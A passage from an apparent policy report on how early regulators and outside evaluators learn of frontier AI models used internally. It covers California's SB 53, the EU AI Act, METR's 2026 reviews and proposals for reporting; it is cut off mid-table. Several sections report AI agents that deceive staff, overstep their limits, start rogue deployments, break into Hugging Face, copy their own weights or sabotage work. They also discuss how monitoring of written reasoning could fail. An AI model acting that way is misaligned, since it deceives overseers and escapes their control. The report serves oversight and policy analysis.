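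As written, the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress on the day Newsom signed SB 53, would go further. Kwon and Casper explain that developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and, on request, give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights. Because this duty would apply before release, a government evaluator could in principle examine a model before its first internal use, and would see far more than a summary.

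The federal bill enforces compliance by banning developers from deploying a model without complying, and it defines "deploy" as releasing a model, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody. A company that ignored a request could therefore break the law for years without facing the ban, as long as it kept the model for its own research. For a model that stays internal, the bill could produce the earliest trigger of all, or no trigger, depending on whether officials know what to ask for and whether the company cooperates.

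### Filings and enforcement so far

Nobody outside the companies and the state government can tell how many companies, if any, are submitting the summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency's web page on SB 53, links to a secure portal for summaries and incident reports but gives no number of filings. The portal was not ready when the law took effect, and according to Mondaq's guide, companies had to use contact details on the agency's website in the meantime. OES must begin publishing annual figures on 1 January 2027, but only about incidents.

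No penalty or lawsuit over a missing summary appears to have become public by late November 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A citizen or a rival company therefore cannot sue to enforce the duty. The Attorney General would need to show that a company had assessed a risk from internal use and failed to summarise it. Without an audit, the evidence would have to come from an employee or an investigation. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, is also small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

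Federal law has not changed the state requirements so far. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Trump administration would prefer a single national law to a patchwork of state rules, but Congress does not appear to have passed one. OES may let companies meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of California's, but not for the quarterly summaries.

California itself is more likely to change the rules. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend stronger measures (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He asked how to widen incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which would cover events like the Hugging Face breach even if nobody is hurt. He also asked for independent checks of companies' frameworks and for outside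 safety evaluators at AI companies. The state published its recommendations on 18 November. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes them as an attempt to close a federal oversight "gap". They include security standards and continuing oversight of developers, but the Legislature would have to turn them into law.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York has already adopted most of the law's text. Of Newsom's proposals, outside evaluators could shorten the delay the most, because an evaluator working inside the company could see a model on the first day of internal use, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

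## The European Union: early notice by training compute, detailed reports at market entry

A company can come under California's law on the first day of a training run without telling anyone. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, once a model passes a certain amount of training compute or is sure to pass it. That can happen months before first internal use, but the notice shows only that a large model exists or is on its way. When the company places the model on the market, it must give a detailed account of what the model can do. Whether internal use counts as placing it on the market is an open legal question.

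### Two weeks from the compute threshold

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The company must then notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. That page includes the Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026, so the two-week limit still applies after that revision.

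The second condition matters because companies allocate computing power for large training runs up front, as *Recital 112* notes. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, and the copy cited here is from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The invented company in the first section sent its compute notice on 28 September 2026. The table shows how the Act could lead to that date if the company settles its plans on 1 August and the main training run performs 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 100 days.

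| Event | Date | Day (first internal use = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Company settles its training plans | 1 August 2026 | −163 |
| Notice due, counting from the plans | 15 August 2026 | −149 |
| Main training run starts | 4 September 2026 | −129 |
| Run passes 10^25 operations | 14 September 2026 | −119 |
| Notice due, counting from that point | 28 September 2026 | −105 |
| First internal use | 11 January 2027 | 0 |
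| Testers find that the model can break into hospital networks | 1 February 2027 | 21 |
| Criminals attack with a stolen copy | 12 April 2027 | 91 |
| Release | 10 May 2027 | 119 |

The company knew in August that it would pass the training-compute limit, so the earlier deadline should apply. Even under the later deadline, the Commission would learn of the model 15 weeks before staff could use it. If the detailed report is due only at release, it would arrive 224 days after the September notice and 28 days after the attack.

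### What the notice leaves out

A notice has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice can be little more than a compute estimate. The European Commission also uses compute, with a lower limit of 10^23 operations, to decide which models count as general-purpose. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it justifies this choice on the grounds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. But it acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

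As training runs grow, notices come earlier and are less useful for telling models apart. A run of 10^27 operations over 100 days passes the limit of 10^25 operations on its first day. The Commission can raise the limit, but notices would then come later. In the example, a limit five times as high would move the crossing from 14 September to 24 October.

The notice is still useful because it identifies a company and a model. That partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator can't ask about a system until it knows the system exists. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules, can ask the company for technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing. The office may not learn much about the model's abilities at that point, though, because on 28 September the invented model was less than a quarter of the way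 through its main training run and there was little to test.

A company can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but this doesn't delay the extra duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they end only when the Commission tells the company it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

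### Gains after the main training run

The compute trigger does not cover changes a company makes to a model after notifying it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat any further development of a model by the company that built it as part of the same model's life, not as a new model, whether it happens before or after market entry. So if a company made a notified model far better at cyberattacks through further training, Article 52 would not require a second notice.

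The guidelines' test for large modifications applies only to companies that adapt someone else's model. Such a company becomes responsible for a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even if this test applied to the original developer, it would miss many capability gains. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which further training on a modest dataset quickly changed a model's abilities, using far less than a third of the original compute. Giving a model more computing power while it works on a task can also improve its performance, and this requires no further training.

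Engineers may adjust an internal model every day, so requiring a new notice each time would send the AI Office a stream of notices about trivial changes. Treating all the versions as one model also prevents a company from escaping its duties by renaming one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the duties run from the start of the main training run through every later phase of development. But without new notices, detecting new abilities depends on the company's own assessments.

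### Does internal use put a model on the market?

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which combine one or more models with the software that people and other programs need to use them. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place a system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market, so the duties for models appear to depend on release.

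Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out a way to reach internal models in three steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff a coding agent would be doing this.
2. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, so companies usually build it into a system before staff rely on it.
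3. According to Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.

If each step holds, the duties for models apply at first internal use. Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that "placing on the market" includes any use in the company's own business. He finds it less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between the two legal terms. He adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest.

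The third step is the easiest to challenge. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, a principle that Pistillo himself applies to a different recital. The next two sentences of Recital 97, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, also help both sides. The first exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The second says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

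The word "always" seems to take the most advanced models out of the exemption, particularly since the sentence cites their potential for serious harm as the reason. But a company could answer that an obligation is "relevant" only if the model is already within the Act's scope. It could also cite Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relies on this article to conclude that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

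The Commission takes a position between the two. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines include using a model for internal processes among their examples of placing it on the market. The Commission's FAQ limits this to processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product could well meet this test. The case is less clear for a model that only helps to build its successor, because the successor isn't yet a product and may never become one. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

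#### The research exemptions

Even if the Act generally covers internal use, Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A general model that also helps the legal department is not exempt. The status of a model built only to automate AI research is less clear, and Pistillo thinks it depends on the purpose of the research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which the Act covers once the system is in service.

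Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals regulation to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. Under that regulation, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, and using a model to find more efficient ways to run the chips that train its successors would be product-oriented.

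The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and the EU's data protection regulation counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. A general discovery about how models learn may also end up in the next product. Because the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", a company might also build a system solely for scientific research around a general-purpose model and argue that at least the system is exempt.

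Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when the model is first used, whether internally or externally. That reading gives the trigger a clear date in theory, but in practice a company can describe the early weeks of internal use as testing.

#### Where the dispute matters most

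A company could delay the trigger further by giving a new model to its American staff first, because Article 3(11) requires use "in the Union". It remains unclear how courts will interpret this phrase. Pistillo points out that another part of Article 2 covers systems outside Europe if someone uses their output inside it, for example when European staff work with research results that the system produced in California. A company that keeps both the model and its results in the United States would have a stronger case for being outside the Act.

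The dispute mainly affects when the detailed report is due if the company intends to release the model in Europe, because the Act already requires the company to manage systemic risks during development. If the company never intends to release the model, the dispute may determine whether the Act applies at all, including the duty to give notice based on compute. Article 52 places that duty on a "provider", and Article 3(3) defines the provider of a general-purpose model as a company that develops it and places it on the market. The FAQ's instruction to notify the AI Office likewise refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company with a purely internal model could therefore argue that it owes no notice, however much compute it uses.

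### The Code's duties across a model's life

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. Changes in a model matter more under the Code's safety and security chapter than under the compute threshold.

Measure 1.2 requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. Kwon and Casper report that crossing certain thresholds in training compute, the computing power a model uses while working, or its access to tools triggers new evaluations. Giving an internal model control over new software could therefore lead to a test even without further training. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. That could stop internal use before anyone outside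 the company needs to respond, but the company sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

Delaney and colleagues note that the Code requires companies to assess a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include this ability. The Code also requires protection against insiders, including models that try to copy their own weights to outside computers or sabotage the company's work.

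The detailed findings, including evaluation results and a description of the model's abilities, go to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report is due when the company places the model on the market. If Pistillo is right about internal use, the invented company's report would be due on 11 January, day 0, instead of 10 May. But the testers discovered the ability involving hospital networks three weeks after day 0, so the warning about it would have to come in an update.

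Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report when a model's abilities change materially, for instance because the model has gained new tools. This could be faster than California's quarterly summaries because the update doesn't have to wait for a set date. The company must update the report once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier case for safety. The February finding in the example would surely qualify, but a series of small improvements might not. If the report is due only at release, there is no report to update during the weeks of internal use.

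Model Reports can also reveal something about models that have no report of their own. Under Measure 7.1, a report covers how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Under Measure 7.3, it includes a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. A company that answers honestly might mention an unreleased model that is already doing this work, and the AI Office could then ask about it. But a high-level description need not give the unreleased model's name or test results, and the AI Office would receive the information only when the released model's report was due.

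Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, from 2 to 15 days depending on severity. Kwon and Casper read this duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure even if the company never releases the model. The Next Web, in its coverage of the Hugging Face breach, took the narrower view that the duty applies only to models on the market. Either way, these reports come after something has gone wrong. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model that stays internal, the AI Office would mostly receive the company's safety framework and a high-level description of its processes, with little about what the model can do.

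### What the Commission can do about an undisclosed model

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission planned to enforce them gently for the first year. It would treat a company that had signed the Code but not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's power to enforce full compliance, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and five days before OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra.

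Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk if it learns of one that nobody has notified. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold because of the model's abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This second power is the closest the Act comes to a trigger based on what a model can do, and it could cover a small model that had become dangerous through later training.

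The Commission must know that an internal model exists before it can use this power. A company's own announcement can be enough, as with Astra. Mythos Preview went unannounced during its six weeks of internal use, so the Commission would have needed a compute notice, a tip from an employee or a partner, or a mention in another model's report. A company that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment, but only after six months. It could also argue in court that the Act doesn't cover internal models, and a ruling might settle that dispute.

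The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A designated internal model belongs on that list, but the Commission must also protect trade secrets, and a company may well claim that the existence of an unreleased model is one. The Commission might then know about a model, and the company might have duties because of it, without the public knowing that it exists.

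## METR's 2026 pilot, and proposals for reports at first internal use

The European Commission can act on an internal model only if it knows the model exists, and the quarterly summaries in California and New York cover only what companies choose to assess. In early 2026, four companies let METR examine the models their staff were using, although no law required it and no release was due. That spring, two groups of researchers proposed what companies should report about such models, and when.

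### A check that did not wait for release

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger that AI agents inside a company start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out as it works. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

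METR assesses a whole company at intervals that don't depend on model releases. METR considers this much more promising for risks from misaligned models than the usual practice of studying one model when it goes on sale. The assessment covers whichever models staff are using at the time, even those the company never sells, and nobody has to decide whether internal use counts as deployment.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. The companies' monitoring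 caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed and 92 days after it opened. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally during the window, on 24 February. If METR examined that model, the assessment became public 84 days after internal use began and six weeks after Anthropic announced the model. A model first used internally on 17 March would have fallen outside the window.

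METR also forecast in the report that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 53 days later. They were in a test started by staff, so they don't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but METR was right about the direction. The forecast was too general for Hugging Face to act on, since it didn't specify a company, target or date.

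### What the companies could withhold

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for permission. They still had a good deal of control:

- A company could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
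- It could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if METR considered it highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell whose agents were the most worrying.

Because companies could withdraw quietly, readers know that four finished, but not whether a fifth started and left after an unwelcome finding. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it was slow to object to redactions. It still stands by its conclusions, and says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

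The pilot was also weaker as an early warning because the companies agreed to a date in advance. A company that expected trouble from a new model could in principle have delayed wider internal use until the window closed. Nothing suggests that any did, and four weeks is a long time to leave a useful model idle. But companies can plan around a fixed window just as they can around a quarterly reporting date, and windows months apart leave far more time between checks.

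### Outside tests before or after broad internal use

METR examined models that staff already had. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies whether outside safety tests took place before or after "broad internal deployment". Its table lists three answers. One company said that outside testers had finished before broad internal use, and another said that they had finished afterwards. The third answered "partial", meaning that outside tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming and cyberattacks took place before broad internal use.

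One company in the survey said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another said it made the same effort for internal and external use. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework and wrote that it had no model at "Critical". The survey therefore predates OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and practice may have changed since.

At least one company reports having had outsiders test a model before broad internal use, so such testing is feasible, though three self-reported answers can't establish what is typical in the industry. Because "broad" is vague, a company could also give a model to several hundred engineers, invite outside testers the following month, and still answer "before".

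### Deeper reviews of single companies

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but no second report appears to have come out by late November. METR's latest general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and draws only on tests of public models. In the meantime, METR had examined two of the companies in more depth.

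METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to review how it monitors its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received the full 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. Under the terms of the review, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators were not free to say that it had. At Anthropic, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

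| Review | Period covered or spent on site, 2026 | Published | Days after it ended | Days after it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 16 February–16 March | 19 May | 64 | 92 |
| Monitoring at OpenAI | 21 July–11 August | 22 October | 72 | 93 |
| Research speed at Anthropic | 12 August–29 October | 5 November | 7 | 85 |

METR published its Anthropic review a week after finishing it, but only because the work had taken so long. In all three cases, about three months passed between the start of the review and the public report. The companies knew the results earlier, so they could fix problems before publication. For everyone else, the reviews were about as slow as a quarterly summary, though far more thorough.

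The Anthropic review shows that outsiders who see only released models can underestimate how much a developer's progress has sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty (the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8), but it brings the estimate close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so real progress may have sped up less.

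The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models in the review, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. If staff began using the first model as soon as its training ended, they had access to it for at least 97 days before METR's report appeared.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives more reason to doubt a trigger that depends on a company's own finding. Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of 15 July. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in the report that it didn't believe those models had reached its threshold for research automation. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the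 threshold. METR's assessment became public 113 days after 15 July.

METR judged a doubling plausible, which is weaker than finding that the threshold had been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in her own name, writing that on her reading Anthropic has already crossed it (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its thresholds. METR's judgment would have been enough to trigger the threshold if the threshold had required only plausibility, as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording did for cyberattacks.

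### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, several companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

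On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can object to these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted content.

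These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of another part of the August risk report under an older agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have stopped publication. Anthropic made no redactions. According to McCandlish, the eleven-week study of research speed was also separate from the embedded team, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

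An evaluator working inside the developer can see a new model on the day staff get it, which is sooner than any reporting rule can achieve. People outside the company may still not hear about it quickly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked AI companies to allow timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about the limits on access. METR didn't specify how many days counted as "timely", and its three earlier reviews took about three months each.

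The METR team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, which affects what it can conclude. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details after internal approval if the stakes justify it. METR relied on architecture in the spring pilot, when it trusted monitoring of the models' written reasoning partly because the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a later model could, an evaluator would first need to know about its architecture.

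Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free access to their models.

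OpenAI was further behind. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, officially for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. That fear would make any embedded evaluator less effective, because evaluators depend on staff to mention models or incidents that nobody thought to document.

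### Two proposals for an earlier clock

Embedded evaluation depends on a company inviting outside evaluators in, but a reporting rule could apply to every developer. Two proposals describe possible rules.

Delaney and colleagues want a company to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should contain a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. They set out three questions for deciding what a company owes its regulator.

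1. **Is the system riskier than anything the company has released?** It is if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A version of a public model without its safety filters therefore counts, even though customers already use the ordinary version.
2. **Does the existing safety case still hold?** If the company has none, the answer is automatically no. If the means, motive or opportunity for harm has grown, or a serious and unforeseen incident has occurred, the company has to update its case within 14 days. The update is comprehensive if the old case has largely failed and covers only the changed parts otherwise.
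3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** Then a report is due anyway, which may largely repeat the previous one.

For Mythos Preview, a report due within 14 days of first internal use would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. It would have drawn on Anthropic's 24-hour review, which missed the most worrying behaviour. But the incidents of the following weeks could each have required an update within another 14 days. Two reports in March, though imperfect, would have given a regulator more information than no report until April.

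In the first section's invented example, the company's engineers get their model on 11 January 2027. Under this rule, a first report would be due on 25 January, before the testers have found anything. On 1 February they find that the model can break into hospital networks. This undermines the safety case, so the agency would hear by 15 February, day 35, instead of on day 49. The hospitals would then be ready on day 65 instead of day 79. That is well before an attack on day 91, but two days too late for one on 15 March, day 63.

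Charnock and colleagues focus on what companies should disclose, and propose questions in four categories: what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who governs their use. They want companies to answer whenever their internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that is sooner. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because a system card would leave out internal work that didn't contribute to the model on sale.

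They single out four disclosures as especially useful for the burden they impose:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in relevant fields;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The second could have brought Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks to a regulator's attention during the six weeks, with a report of one paragraph. But the proposal sets no specific deadline for reporting a significant change, so the only firm limit is 90 days, which for Mythos Preview would have ended on 25 May, seven weeks after the announcement.

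### What companies would have to give away

Companies' most obvious objection is that such reports contain trade secrets, and the heavy redactions to METR's autumn review at Anthropic show that the worry is real. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but still thinks Anthropic made the right decision.

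Both proposals call for a public summary and a confidential version for regulators or trusted evaluators. Delaney and colleagues add that confidentiality alone should not justify withholding important safety information from a regulator with proper legal authority. Having two versions is a good solution as far as timing goes, because a company's competitors are not the people meant to respond. But it works only if the recipient can act on the report, and it is doubtful that California's Office of Emergency Services can.

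Confidential filing works less well for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for telling whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can confirm a company's profits in private because there is an agreed way to calculate them. Without such agreement, an evaluator who confirms that a model is safe is offering a personal judgment, and other researchers can't improve the methods if they never see the evidence. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it considers ideal.

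Delayed publication is a possible compromise. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators and auditors first, and the public a little later, how an internal model is related to the company's public ones. Test results could also be published after a delay, since they lose much of their commercial value once the model is on sale. Some models are never released, so a rule for them would need a fixed date, such as a year after first internal use.

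#### Leaks and theft

A report on how a company guards against its own staff could help a dishonest employee get around those safeguards, so Delaney and colleagues put this material in a separate confidential annex. They also suggest that companies consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report, since it would learn from a description of the monitoring what to avoid.

Anyone who receives the annex becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March. It also disclosed that in May attackers had probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it increased its spending on security. A state agency with fewer specialists could be easier to attack.

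Evaluators can reduce the security risk by leaving sensitive material with the developer. During the pilot at OpenAI, they used the company's devices, which never left the premises. At Anthropic, the embedded team is bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. A regulator could inspect sensitive details the same way and keep only a short filing. This answers most of the security objection, but the regulator can't inspect anything until it knows there is something to inspect, so the short filing still has to arrive early.

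#### Cost and haste

Cost is a weak objection to the proposed reports for companies that spend billions on computing. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate what their reports would cost, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Later reports could reuse material from system cards and the confidential summaries for California and New York. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report only on its riskiest model, reuse recent tests that are still valid, and keep the report short when little has changed.

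A better objection is that a thorough outside review has taken about three months, so it can't fit into 14 days. The company would have to write the first report alone. Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports, and that outsiders would struggle to verify them. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them, but a report can also be wrong unintentionally. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A quick company report and a slower outside review would complement each other, provided that readers of the report know the review is still to come.

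A duty to disclose could also make companies less keen to look for problems, a risk that Charnock and colleagues mention in connection with internal governance. Delaney and colleagues' proposal would partly address this by requiring a company that leaves out a listed kind of evidence to explain why that evidence would be uninformative. Failure to run a test would then at least be visible.

#### Racing

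Confidential filing also addresses much of the worry that disclosure would make competitors speed up, because they would not see the figures. It doesn't help with what is made public, and the redacted public version still included METR's main finding, that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding might push another company to do more research with its own internal models, though nobody has shown that it did. Companies already advertise similar claims about their own research when it suits them, so a duty to report would add less pressure than it would in an industry that kept quiet. The objection still applies to detailed figures on computing power, which companies rarely volunteer.

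### A model that is never finished

A rule that takes effect at first internal use needs a start date, which can be hard to set because internal models change continuously. Charnock and colleagues accept that there may be no natural moment to report, so they tie reports to significant changes in risk or use. They also propose that companies report new kinds of privileged work, such as generating training data, even if the company thinks its existing safety case covers them. Delaney and colleagues leave small changes, such as one new tool or a bug fix, to the quarterly report.

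Like Anthropic's 30-day clause, both solutions let the company decide when a change is large enough to trigger the deadline. Delaney and colleagues leave less to the company's judgment in some cases. Their definition covers any next-generation model and any model without safety filters, and a company with no safety case has to write one. But an existing model that improves a little every week might not trigger the deadline before the next quarterly date, up to three months later.

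The day a new model becomes available beyond its testing team would be easy to check, because access controls already record who can use it. A company could postpone that day by enlarging the "testing team", unless the rule limited the team's size. For an existing model, the rule could require new tests after a stated amount of further training or a new level of access to the company's systems, whether or not anyone considers the change significant. These triggers would sometimes lead to tests of a model that had barely improved, and they would miss a small change that mattered a great deal. Charnock and colleagues leave a more concrete definition of "significant change" to future work.

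## Economic statistics: how late jobs, output and productivity figures arrive

Governments already base large decisions on figures that arrive weeks or months after the events they describe. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts jobs and measures productivity, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures gross domestic product (GDP), and the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. Some of these figures take as long to arrive as an outside review of an AI company takes, but the agencies announce the delay in advance.

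### Five calendars

Each statistic covers a reference period, such as a month or a quarter. The table counts days from the middle of that period to publication, because that is about how long, on average, an event in the period takes to show up in published data.

| Series | Period described | First figure | Day | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | September 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 20 | Days 55 and 83, then a benchmark around day 510 |
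| GDP | July–September 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 75 | Days 102 and 130, then a yearly update around day 410 |
| Labour productivity | April–June 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 82 | Days 110 and 173, with more possible later |
| Total factor productivity | 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 260 | BLS revised the 2024 figure on day 535 |
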